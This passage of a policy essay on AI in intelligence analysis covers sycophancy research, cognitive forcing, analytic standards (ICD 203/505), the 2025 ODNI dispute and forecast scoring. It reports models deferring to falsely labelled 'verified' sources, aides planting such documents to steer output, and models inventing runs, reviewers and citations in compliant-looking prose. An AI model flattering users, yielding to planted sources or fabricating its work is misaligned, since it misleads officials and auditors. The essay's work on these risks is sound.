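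*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) review earlier experiments that found more sycophancy when users asserted something than when they asked about it, and even more when they sounded convinced. A leader who already holds the conclusion will tend to make confident assertions, which raises the risk of a sycophantic answer.

Users' wrong suggestions seem to have less effect on the strongest models, at least on short factual questions, where Zhou and colleagues found that they seldom changed the models' answers. But a model that keeps its answer when a user disagrees can still change it to match a document. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, took questions that eight models had answered correctly and added a note that a "verified source" gave a different, wrong answer. Seven of the models changed their answers on 45 to 88 percent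 of the questions. For most of these seven, the note had more effect than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, followed neither the source nor the user.

Deference to sources and deference to users also seem to be partly separate inside a model. Kumar and Chopra identified a pattern of internal activity associated with each, then removed the patterns one at a time. In the open model Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points and agreement with wrong users by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and agreement with wrong users by 42. Training a model not to flatter users may therefore do little to reduce its deference to documents.

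Following a verified source is often right, and an agency wants its model to rely on a new intercept over its training data. The danger is that anyone can label a source as verified. An aide who can't get the model to produce the minister's conclusion could put her opinion in a paper, call it a verified finding, and add it to the file.

### What confirmation does to people who are wrong

The best evidence on how people treat an AI that confirms their mistake comes from two trivia tournaments. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had 23 experienced players form nine teams, which chose their AI teammates from 16 agents. In one part of the game, a team agreed on a guess, saw two AIs' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams made 1,440 such decisions.

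They mostly used the AIs well. Their first guesses were right 43 percent of the time and their final answers 82 percent. They gave up a right answer after misleading AI advice in only 1.7 percent of the relevant cases, and missed correct help in 3.9 percent.

The exception was when one AI confirmed the team's wrong guess while the other offered the right answer. Teams then missed the right answer 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent when no AI had confirmed their mistake. Among teams that were confident in their guess, the rates were 81 and 8 percent.

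The 64.5 percent comes from 31 cases, so the true rate could be from about 45 to 80 percent. Gor and colleagues observed these cases rather than assigning them at random, and the questions where an AI made the same mistake as the players may have been unusually misleading. The players also had a reason to keep their guess, since the team and one AI outnumbered the other AI. Still, these were skilled players competing for prizes, and they had the right answer in front of them, whereas a minister whose staff have filtered the runs doesn't see it.

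The tournaments also suggest how to present an unwelcome answer. Teams abandoned wrong guesses 12 percent more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues in the question. A minister will probably find "the central bank's reserves cover 14 months of imports" more persuasive than a general warning that sanctions often fail.

### Committing to a judgement first

Under a judgement-first rule, the minister would write down her own estimate and her reasons before seeing the AI's. This is a kind of cognitive forcing, a term for designs that stop people from quickly accepting an answer and make them think.

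In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals, with help from a simulated AI. Some people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who got suggestions with explanations straight away. The main comparison pooled these three groups, so it doesn't isolate the effect of deciding first.

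*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) recounts that people also found the designs that worked best frustrating or cumbersome. A minister, unlike a participant in an experiment, can tell her office to stop using them.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

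People who answer a question before seeing an AI's suggestion can still abandon a right answer. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people each answer 20 questions about meals for diabetics, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had first got right, or 46 percent. When the AI was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers, or 42 percent. Their accuracy rose from 65 to 68 percent, while the AI alone scored about 78 percent. Because everyone answered alone first, the experiment can't show whether they would have switched more often if they had seen the AI's suggestion from the start.

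Chen and colleagues then tried six aids on groups of 18. Accuracy improved significantly when participants saw the AI's confidence beside their own. It did not improve significantly when the AI asked reflective questions or when participants entered how confident they were. Effort doesn't seem to improve accuracy if people learn nothing new about when the AI is wrong.

Whether it helps decision-makers to commit to a judgement first depends partly on whether that judgement is right. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found in 1955 that people who had written down a judgement were less likely to give in to a group that was unanimously wrong. The commitment helped them because the group was wrong, but it would presumably also have made them slower to accept a correction.

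By Chen and colleagues' figures, if participants had switched answers half as often in both directions, they would have kept 47 more right answers but lost 100 corrections. Their final accuracy would have been about 65 percent, almost the same as they had scored without the AI. Switching less would have helped if the AI had been wrong much more often.

A judgement-first rule is most useful for an official who has no firm view and might otherwise adopt the AI's. It does much less for a leader who already holds the conclusion, because her main temptation is to trust an AI that agrees with her. All the teams in the trivia tournaments recorded a guess first, and they still held on to wrong guesses when an AI confirmed them. Writing down her conclusion could also make it harder for her to abandon.

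But the note can also show that the AI did not persuade the minister. If she wrote 85 percent on Monday and the AI analysis on Tuesday reaches the same conclusion, her office can see that she had made up her mind before the analysis existed. Several years of such notes would also show how often she is right when her estimate differs from the AI's.

She could reduce the hardening by giving a probability, which she can lower from 85 to 70 percent without announcing a reversal, and by naming something that would change her mind. The note should also stay private, since retreating from a public position is harder. It should stay sealed until the AI runs have finished. If the staff who write the prompt read it, or someone puts it in the file, the rule will have exposed both them and the model to the answer she wants.

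### Controlling the question and the runs

Measures aimed at the reader depend on her resisting an analysis that flatters the views she already holds. An agency can instead make such an analysis harder to produce.

One way is to fix the question in advance. An office that doesn't report to the minister's political staff would write it in neutral terms, with a date and a clear test, such as "What is the probability that Country A's president leaves office before 31 December?" Wording can change a model's answers. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a model on the same items under three framings. On topics prone to sycophancy, the model agreed 93 percent of the time when the prompt set up a casual chat with a friend, 5 percent when it was neutral, and 2 percent when it asked for an expert's honest assessment.

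Without the friendly framing, the model mostly declined to endorse either side, so neutral wording did not necessarily produce good judgements. An agency should require a probability and ask about both outcomes in separate runs. If the model gives a 70 percent chance that the president will fall in one set of runs and a 60 percent chance that he will survive in another, the two add up to 130 percent, and the wording is changing the answer.

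A fixed, neutral question can still be the wrong one to ask. For example, the answer to "Could sanctions contribute to instability?" is nearly always yes. The office that writes the question also has to choose one whose answer would matter to the decision. It should control the documents too, removing labels such as "verified" unless someone has verified the material, and marking the minister's own papers as the position under test.

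Another option is to have someone else write the prompts, ideally an analyst who doesn't know what the minister thinks. This works for obscure questions but is much less useful once she has given a speech on the subject, because the analyst has heard it and a model with web access can find it. A model that retains earlier conversations may also have a record of her opinion from last month. The analyst should then use a fresh session and leave out her name and office.

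Reporting all runs prevents the agency from giving the minister only the ones that support her view. If the agency decides beforehand on 20 runs, and 4 of them predict the president's fall, she also sees the 16 that do not. The count shows how unusual the favourable answer was, but it shouldn't be presented as a 20 percent probability, since the model may be repeating one mistake.

The count is only as complete as the input record. Automatic logging will record the 30 prompts an aide tries on the official system, but not those he tries on his own phone before submitting the wording that worked. With a fixed question, he can't choose the wording, so the two measures work better together.

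### Dissent from junior staff

Someone still has to tell the minister that 16 of the 20 runs contradicted her conclusion, and that person usually works for her. An AI could in principle make this easier by raising the objection itself.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on AI-supported dissent with 96 people in 24 groups. Roles were assigned at random, with three senior members and one junior member in each group, and the junior member held a minority view. In one condition, an AI posted a counterargument to the majority in the chat every eight messages. In another, the junior member could also send the AI a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. Because the AI kept posting its own counterarguments, the senior members couldn't tell which ones came from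 their colleague.

The AI's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and left people more satisfied. Having the AI present a junior member's objections as its own increased participation, but junior members felt less safe and less satisfied, although the design was meant to protect them. One possible reason is that when the seniors dismiss the objection, the junior member can't defend it without revealing that it was hers.

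The experiment measured how people felt and took part, so it doesn't show whether groups decided better. A senior role in a chat room also carries little power compared with a minister's control over careers. The result still favours having an AI routinely object to every major conclusion in its own name, rather than giving frightened staff a secret channel. It would also be a mistake to count the relayed objections as sincere dissent, since readers who think an objection comes from a machine will give it less weight than one from a colleague.

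### Who would enforce it

Every measure so far assumes that someone can impose it on a leader who doesn't want it. A dispute in the United States in 2025 shows how hard that can be, even with human analysts and established standards.

President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, claiming that it was working with Venezuela's government. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, had concluded in February that the government was not directing the gang. On 24 March, a top adviser to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, asked the council to reconsider. He conceded that the government might not be specifically directing the gang, but called a link between them "common sense", according to Reuters' *US official's email on gang assessment sparks concern inside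 intel agencies* (2025).

Savage, Barnes and Haberman of the New York Times reported that on 3 April the adviser, Joe Kent, asked for "some rewriting" so that the document "is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. The final memo, dated 7 April, kept the main judgement.

Gabbard's office called the Times story "false and fabricated" and accused the council's acting chair and his deputy of politicising intelligence themselves. In CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, Emily Harding finds that accusation very hard to believe, but she also gives an innocent reading of Kent's request. More than a month had passed, officials had new interviews with detained migrants, and asking analysts to revisit an old judgement is normal. The FBI, which had conducted some of those interviews, partly dissented from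 the council's view. The innocent reading fits the first email better than the second, where the stated reason for rewriting was how others might use the document.

Gabbard then dismissed the council's two most senior officers. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wrote to her in May 2025 to complain that she should have told Congress and that she had answered none of his four earlier letters. In August she revoked 37 people's security clearances, saying they had politicised intelligence. One of them, who had served for 41 years, writes in *Purged by Tweet* that he received no specific allegation (Hannah 2026). In June 2026 an acting successor removed about 50 career and political staff within days, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta 2026).

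Critics, including Curlee (2026) in *What They Want to Hear*, think these removals have taught analysts to keep quiet. Some evidence supports them. An annual survey by the CIA's ombudsman found a significant rise in the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis, according to a report in The Atlantic quoted in Outside the Beltway's *CIA Concerns* (2026). The agency hasn't published the survey, and it isn't clear how many people responded. Because the survey was voluntary, worried employees may have been more likely to answer.

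Both sides claim to be defending objective analysis, so a rule that only requires objectivity won't settle their dispute. A rule about reporting AI runs would be easier to check, because whether someone ran a question 20 times and reported only 4 of the runs is a matter of fact. But in the United States, the office that enforces analytic standards and the ombudsman who hears complaints from across the agencies both work under the director of national intelligence, whom the president can dismiss at any time. Former CIA official O'Neill (2026) suggests in *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* that the director's office may now serve a more political function.

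Inspectors general and Congress are further from the president's control, though Congress acts slowly and mostly when the other party runs it. The Republican-led Congress gave the agencies little scrutiny in the first two years of Trump's second term, according to *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, nearly two years after the emails, and Himes then plans to investigate whether analysts have censored themselves. An outside body usually can't act in time to stop a leader from misusing an AI analysis, but if the runs are stored where the leader can't have them deleted, it can discover the misuse afterwards.

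### Whether an AI could resist better than staff

An AI has no career, pension or security clearance to lose. The analysts in the Venezuela case held to their judgement, and at least two who had worked on it lost their jobs, which other analysts will have noticed. What happened to them won't affect a model's answer to the same question next year unless someone includes it in the prompt.

Some evidence supports this argument. Seo and colleagues found that a model's accuracy differed by at most two percentage points whether users said they would evaluate its response or said they always trusted AI. The same was true whether users told it not to let them down with a wrong answer or told it that accuracy wasn't essential. An AI could also give staff some protection when they disagree with a minister, because it is easier for a nervous aide to say "The standard runs put it at 20 percent" than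 "I think you're wrong, Minister."

But the same models followed opinions that came with no threat, whereas an analyst who has studied Country A for twenty years may not care what the minister thinks about its economy. A leader also has little reason to threaten a model, because she can have its instructions rewritten, switch suppliers or ask again, all of which are faster and quieter than dismissing an analyst. Even if the model has no career to protect, its supplier has contracts to protect.

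Analysts can also complain to an ombudsman, testify to Congress or resign, which a model in an agency's system normally can't do. The public knows about Kent's emails because people inside the agencies were troubled by them and passed them on. If an AI gives an unwelcome answer, then a welcome one after someone changes its instructions, it won't tell anyone about the change.

The argument therefore holds when someone the leader can't easily replace controls the system's question, documents, version and number of runs. She can still overrule the system's answer, but only openly and with the answer on file. The argument fails for a chatbot she controls herself, because she can keep asking until it gives the answer she wants.

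## Adapting intelligence standards to AI

US intelligence agencies could require these measures without a change in the law. ICD 203, the directive on analytic standards, lets each agency write supplemental standards for its own mission. ODNI also expects agencies to apply the existing standards to suit a product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers.

ODNI doesn't seem to have revised the directive for AI. The Federation of American Scientists' public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still had the 2015 version in July 2026. But the list omits the technical amendment of December 2022, so it could be missing another small change.

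### What the standards assume about the author

ICD 203 assumes that a human analyst reached the judgement she signed and knows which reports persuaded her. Neither is certain when a language model did much of the analysis.

| Standard | What it already requires | What it assumes about the author | What would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | Awareness of one's own assumptions, and methods that reveal bias | The reasoning is her own, so she can examine it | A neutral question, the analyst's own estimate first, adversarial review |
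| Source quality | A description of sources, data and methods | She knows what she relied on | Input record |
| Uncertainty | Likelihood and confidence, with reasons | She weighed the sources before choosing a probability | The system's past record, and a confidence statement written by a person |
| Evidence and judgement | Information kept apart from assumptions and judgements | She knows which is which | Quotations that someone has checked against the input record |
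| Alternatives | An assessment of plausible rival explanations | She might have adopted one of them | Model disagreement, adversarial review |
| Change | An explanation of how the judgement differs from earlier ones | She changed her mind for a reason | Reruns with the old model and the old documents |
| Accuracy | The most accurate judgement possible, including on hard questions | Her past record is a guide to her next judgement | Scores for each version of the model |

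ICD 203's objectivity standard warns analysts to be alert to the influence of existing judgements. McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst who was then a fellow at Harvard, argues in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) that a fair reading extends this warning to other influences on an analyst's reasoning, which would include an AI tool. But analysts who examine their own reasoning will find only their own assumptions. If a model's draft leaves out the possibility that Country A is bluffing, an analyst who adopts the draft can examine her reasoning honestly and find nothing wrong.

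McMahon thinks the term "methodologies" in the source standard is broad enough to include a caveat about AI's part in a report. But he notes that an analyst may not know that AI produced the findings she is using. An automatic record of inputs solves this problem for an agency's own systems, though not for a report from an ally.

An AI tool summarising evidence can introduce a judgement with a single word. In one of McMahon's examples, a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. The tool might write that he drove "evasively", and the next analyst could take that for something the team saw. McMahon wants the tool to give the team's observations first and any interpretation separately, with a source on what counter-surveillance driving looks like. He also wants it to revise its findings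 if a later report shows that someone else was driving.

Considering alternative explanations is useful partly because an analyst who takes one seriously sometimes ends up preferring it. A model that has already written its conclusion will list five alternatives on request, whatever the evidence. McMahon would have the model explain why each one is less persuasive, and whether the weakness is in the evidence, the assumptions or the analysis. This helps, but a model can write those explanations just as easily. An alternative deserves more attention if another model, or a reviewer with the same documents, prefers it.

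The standard on change needs the most adaptation. When a human analyst raises her estimate, readers can ask what she learned. An AI system's estimate can also rise because the agency has installed a new model. Suppose the old model put the chance of an attack at 30 percent in January, and the new model, with 15 more reports, puts it at 65 percent in March. The agency can run both models on both sets of documents to see how much of the increase came from the new reports and how much from the new model.

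| | January's documents | March's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 40% |
| New model | 55% | 65% |

The new reports account for 10 points of the rise and the new model for 25. A minister who heard only that the estimate had more than doubled would think the situation at the border had become much worse. The agency can separate these two effects only if it kept the old model and a record of January's inputs.

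### A duty of independent judgement

McMahon would add a paragraph to the objectivity standard. Analysts who use generative AI to inform a judgement "must rely on their own, independent judgment" when they write the assessment. They would also have to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence, and follow the intelligence agencies' AI ethics framework and their own agency's policies. He limits the duty to assessments and judgements, so it wouldn't cover the large volumes of data that software sorts beforehand.

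He also wants a standing working group to study how AI affects the standards and whether the tools improve analysis, and to recommend changes to ICD 203. His third proposal is a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine a project has failed and work out why. One committee would write scenarios in which agencies use an AI tool to assess a flashpoint. A second would look for ways the tool could contribute to an intelligence failure, and the agencies would base guidelines on the findings. The members would come from law, business and universities as well as intelligence. A pre-mortem needs no record of past failures, so it suits a technology agencies have only just started to use.

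If an AI system is more accurate than an analyst on some class of question, the proposed duty to rely strictly on her own judgement would make her assessments worse. McMahon probably means that she should think for herself, not that her view should always prevail. But nobody can tell from a finished assessment whether she thought for herself. A version that an auditor could check might read: "Analysts must record their own estimate before seeing the system's, and explain any difference between that estimate and the published one." Even then, her estimate isn't fully independent if a model chose the reports she read.

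Seven months after McMahon's paper, ODNI adopted something similar in a different directive, ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under this directive, staff remain responsible and accountable for analysis they derive from AI, and must be able to challenge, reject or replace the AI's findings. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the intelligence data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Where relevant, agencies must also design AI tools so that staff can follow ICD 203.

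Requiring analysts to be accountable for a judgement is weaker than requiring them to reach it independently. An analyst who signs a model's conclusion without thinking about it is still accountable for it, and may not realise this until the conclusion proves wrong. Apart from its section on risk management, ICD 505 also doesn't apply to AI that anyone can use free of charge, provided the agency hasn't modified the tool and uses it lawfully and on the same terms as the public. The disclosure and accountability rules therefore don't cover an officer who consults a free chatbot on those terms.

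The directive's risk-management rules build on President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, which President Trump rescinded in June 2026. The directive was still on the Federation of American Scientists' list the following month, and its rules on accountability and disclosure don't refer to the memorandum.

### What British officials asked for

In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) studied how analysts should present AI-derived intelligence to senior British officials. The research was commissioned by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for ministers. Thirty analysts and officials took part in interviews and focus groups. Another 16 senior officials worked through an invented election-security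 crisis using made-up results from a machine-learning classifier.

Those 16 officials were more suspicious of AI than of other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with results nobody could explain, and they wanted other intelligence to corroborate the classifier. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They were willing to open an investigation because of an AI finding, but not to take high-stakes action on that finding alone.

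Officials may still need protection from unwarranted authority. The exercise took place in January 2024, with officials who knew researchers were watching, and Hughes and colleagues expect the suspicion to fade as people get used to AI. A classifier's score is also much less persuasive than a well-written argument. The exercise tested what made officials more confident in AI, but not whether they believed it more readily when it agreed with them.

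Hughes and colleagues make six recommendations:

- The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets Britain's analytic standards, should write guidance on AI-related uncertainty, with standard terms and a threshold for telling readers that AI was used.
- Assessments should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request.
- The academy that trains analysts should find out what AI training they need.
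- Decision-makers and their staff should have basic training in AI and in how agencies check it.
- Experts should offer decision-makers a short, optional briefing just before a high-stakes meeting that depends on AI-derived intelligence.
- A formal programme should accredit AI systems for robustness, security, transparency and a record of known bias.

The accreditation programme would give officials evidence of reliability that they can't gather themselves, as long as it tests systems on the kinds of questions officials ask. The training is riskier because its stated purpose is to build decision-makers' trust, and Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to over-rely on it. A better purpose would be to help officials tell good answers from bad ones, and the trainers should measure whether it does. The briefings should probably be mandatory, because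 a minister who likes the conclusion is most likely to skip them.

It is difficult to decide when to disclose AI use. Most participants thought a finished product need only mention that AI had been used, since the analyst has already allowed for its weaknesses. One pointed out that describing a tool in detail could lead officials to give it more weight and ignore other sources. Analysts could disclose AI use whenever removing its contribution would change the likelihood term or the confidence rating. This rule would nearly always cover a model that supplied the central argument, but rarely a translation tool.

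Hughes and colleagues would also simplify the technical measures before they reach the minister. Analysts would reduce a system's error rates and other statistics to its accuracy and its historic consistency, then combine those into one "statistical confidence" rating. They would consider that rating when choosing the usual likelihood term and confidence statement. This spares the minister statistics she may not understand, but it also hides the system's track record, which seems to affect people's acceptance of advice more than stated confidence does. Giving her one figure from that record would be a reasonable compromise.

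Britain's standards suit AI better than ICD 203 in one respect. They already require analysis to be auditable, so requiring a record of inputs would need no new principle. The UK government published its guide to explaining uncertainty in 2025, but it isn't clear whether the Professional Head has since issued the AI guidance that Hughes and colleagues recommended.

### One assessment, written twice

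An AI system might answer a question about Country A like this:

> Country A will attack Country B before June. It has stockpiled fuel along the border for an offensive, talks have collapsed, and its leaders are determined to recover the disputed province.

Under an adapted standard, the same material could read:

> Country A is likely (55–80 percent) to attack Country B before 1 June. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it assumes that the fuel at the border is for an attack, and cloud has hidden the area from our satellites since 3 March. In January we judged an attack unlikely. We changed our view after images from 28 February showed fuel stocks at three times their January level. A's delegation left the talks on 2 March without agreeing a date for more. One official in A's foreign ministry, who does not attend cabinet, says the president has decided to take the disputed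 province. Before seeing any AI output, the lead analyst estimated 55 percent. Four AI models then answered the question 20 times each. Three averaged 65, 70 and 75 percent. The fourth averaged 30 percent, and its answers attributed the fuel to A's annual exercise. These models have no scored record on questions of this kind. The strongest objection, which our reviewer graded as serious, is that A moved similar amounts of fuel before its exercise in each of the last three springs. We cannot rule out that this fuel is also for an exercise. Field hospitals near the border would point to an attack. If none has appeared by mid-April, an exercise becomes more likely. An AI system drafted this text from 41 reports, and an analyst checked every citation. The file holds the prompts, all 80 runs, the documents and the edits.

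In the first version, "for an offensive" is an assumption and "talks have collapsed" is an interpretation, but both read like reported facts. The claim that the leaders are determined relies on one official who wasn't in the room. A minister who read only the first version would have no reason to ask about the annual exercise.

The second version is more than seven times as long, and many ministers wouldn't finish it. Following the layered approach that Hughes and colleagues recommend, the minister could receive a few sentences and her staff the rest:

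> Country A is likely (55–80 percent) to attack Country B before 1 June. We have low confidence in this judgement, mainly because the fuel at the border may be for A's annual exercise. One of four AI models predicts the exercise rather than an attack. Field hospitals would be evidence of an attack.

This takes about 12 seconds to read and keeps the most important reason for doubt. An agency should write the short version at the same time as the long one and have the same reviewer approve both, because caveats often disappear when someone else shortens the text.

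### Whether analytic standards work

There is little evidence that ICD 203 has made intelligence more accurate. In *ODNI as an Analytic Ombudsman* (2019), Alexandru Marcoci, Ans Vercammen and Mark Burgman identify three assumptions behind the directive: that evaluators can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgements.

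Marcoci and colleagues tested the first assumption in *Better Together* (2019). Fifteen raters used a scoring guide based on ICD 203 to mark 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters were unreliable despite training and practice, so a report's mark depended heavily on who read it. Averages across several raters were much more reliable, and the researchers recommend using at least three.

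A standard formula shows why averaging helps. If a single rater's marks have reliability *r*, where 1 means that all the variation in marks comes from real differences between reports, the average of *k* raters has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.4, three raters reach a reliability of 0.67 and five reach 0.77. An agency that uses one rater per product therefore gets marks that are mostly noise. Using three would triple the work per product, so the agency would have to evaluate fewer products. The formula assumes that raters make independent mistakes, so three copies of one AI model wouldn't count as three raters.

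An experiment in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), by David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami, bears on the third assumption. The researchers tested analysis of competing hypotheses, a well-known way to meet the standard on alternatives, in which analysts list the possible explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. Analysts who had just learned the technique were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no particular method. The researchers got far better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging them across analysts, which together cut the average error by 61 percent.

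That was a test of one technique on an artificial problem, so it doesn't show that the standards as a whole are useless. It does suggest that an agency shouldn't assume a more structured argument is more accurate. Software could apply both statistical steps to AI estimates at almost no cost.

The adapted standard can be worthwhile even if accuracy stays the same, because its purpose is to help readers give an analysis the weight it deserves. If "low confidence" leads a minister to wait for the next satellite pass, the standard has worked. An agency could test this without waiting years by taking past questions with known answers, giving some officials the bare conclusion and others the adapted version, and comparing how many right and wrong conclusions each group accepts.

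### Compliant prose

A language model can write every sentence of the adapted assessment without doing the work it describes. It has learned what such assessments look like, so it can invent the four models, the reviewer and the three earlier springs. ICD 203 used to impose some effort, because an analyst had to think of a rival explanation before writing one down. A reader can no longer infer that effort from the text, and an evaluator who marks only the text will give the invented version full marks.

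In *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question posted through Air University, an intelligence staff in the US Air Force ask how anyone could verify that a language model meets the standards of objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources. They don't propose an answer, but they point out that a model may give different answers to identical inputs and may fabricate its sources, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did the same.

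Auditors can help keep AI analysis from carrying undue authority by testing the system as well as grading its writing. For traceability, they can draw 200 citations at random and count how many support the sentences they are attached to. For political independence, they can run the same question and documents twice, once with a note that the minister expects sanctions to succeed and once with a note that she expects them to fail. If the average estimate of success is 62 percent with the first note and 48 percent with the second, the system fails. For objectivity, they can describe the same invented troop movements and change only which country is making them. If the model predicts an attack 70 percent of the time for a rival and 45 percent for an ally, and nothing in the documents explains the difference, the bias comes from the model.

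The agency would have to repeat these tests for every new version of a model. It could include them in the continuing or periodic tests for unexpected changes in performance that ICD 505 already requires. The tests also can't show that a particular assessment is honest. Someone has to compare the text with the input record and confirm that the 80 runs exist and that a reviewer objected. An agency should give priority to requirements it can check this way, and expect less from those that only affect wording.

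### Officials who don't go through an analyst

Analytic standards apply to the people who write intelligence assessments, but an official can now ask an AI system instead of reading one. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues that the intelligence agencies already supply a rapidly shrinking share of the information that reaches decision-makers. Stricter rules could make that share shrink faster. If an agency takes two days to answer and includes five paragraphs of caveats, some officials will turn to a chatbot that answers in ten seconds without any.

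In the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, the former senior CIA analyst Schlickenmaier warns that intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they notice. He sees AI adding to the pressure for radical change in how they serve their customers. His article, *Software-Defined Intelligence*, proposes investments and policy changes built around six forms of what he calls software-defined intelligence. Martin's article in the same journal treats intelligence as delegation. On that view, an official who questions a chatbot is still delegating, but to a supplier that owes her no explanation of its sources and has no duty to tell her when its view changes.

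The best response is to build intelligence standards into the tools. A government that buys a chatbot for its officials can require the chatbot to give a probability range and the main reason for doubt whenever it answers a question about the future, and to keep a record automatically. The government can also require officials to send any AI analysis to an analyst before quoting it in a formal decision paper. A minister could still use a chatbot on her own phone, but together the two rules would cover most official business.

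Added caveats also take up analysts' time. Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI output by hand could use up the time the AI saved. Under ICD 203, analysts must explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones, but they can leave the explanation out of a recurring product, such as a daily crisis report, when nothing has changed. They must also avoid boilerplate. An agency could limit AI caveats in the same way. Software would record every run, and analysts would mention the models in the text only when the models disagreed, had a poor record or supplied the main argument.

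### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

An agency could instead ignore how an AI analysis is written and measure how often its predictions are right, so that fluent prose gives a system no advantage. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, showed that this is practical for human analysts by comparing 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The forecasts were very good overall but too cautious, especially on the harder questions and those that mattered most for policy.

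Software can put hundreds of questions to an AI system in a day, which should make the system easier to score than a human analyst. But the agency has to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, because the outcomes of past events may be in the model's training data. If it asks 50 questions a month and each takes six months to resolve, it will have 300 scores after a year, and by then the supplier may well have replaced the model.

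Scores can also hide whether a system gives warning of rare events, which is what matters most. Suppose 20 coups occur in 1,000 cases. A system that gives every case a 2 percent chance has a Brier score of about 0.020, where 0 is perfect, but gives no warning. A second system gives 40 cases a 30 percent chance, 12 of which turn out to be coups, and gives the rest a chance of just under 1 percent. Its score of about 0.016 looks almost the same, although it picked out more than half of the coups in advance.

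Many judgements never get a score. There may be no clear way to test an assessment of why a foreign leader abandoned a treaty, and a forecast of an attack will look wrong if it leads a government to prevent the attack. Relying only on scores would also tempt an agency's analysts to ask the AI easy questions, although ICD 203 tells them not to avoid hard ones.

Rules about form and scores for accuracy depend on each other, because nobody can score a vague forecast. ICD 203 notes that clear wording makes it possible to check accuracy later, but it doesn't require anyone to keep score. AI may make the missing records easier to keep. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that AI tools can log each step of an analyst's work, including the rejected hypotheses that a finished report normally leaves out.

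A register would therefore be a useful addition to the accuracy standard. Whenever an AI system gives a probability for an event with a set date, software would record the question, the probability and the model's version, and an office outside the drafting team would later record what happened. That office would need some protection from officials whose favourite forecasts it scores poorly, which is hard to provide if, as Curlee argues, analysts are learning from firings to keep quiet. Until a model has enough entries in the register, its assessments should include a statement that it has no scored record, as the rewritten assessment does.
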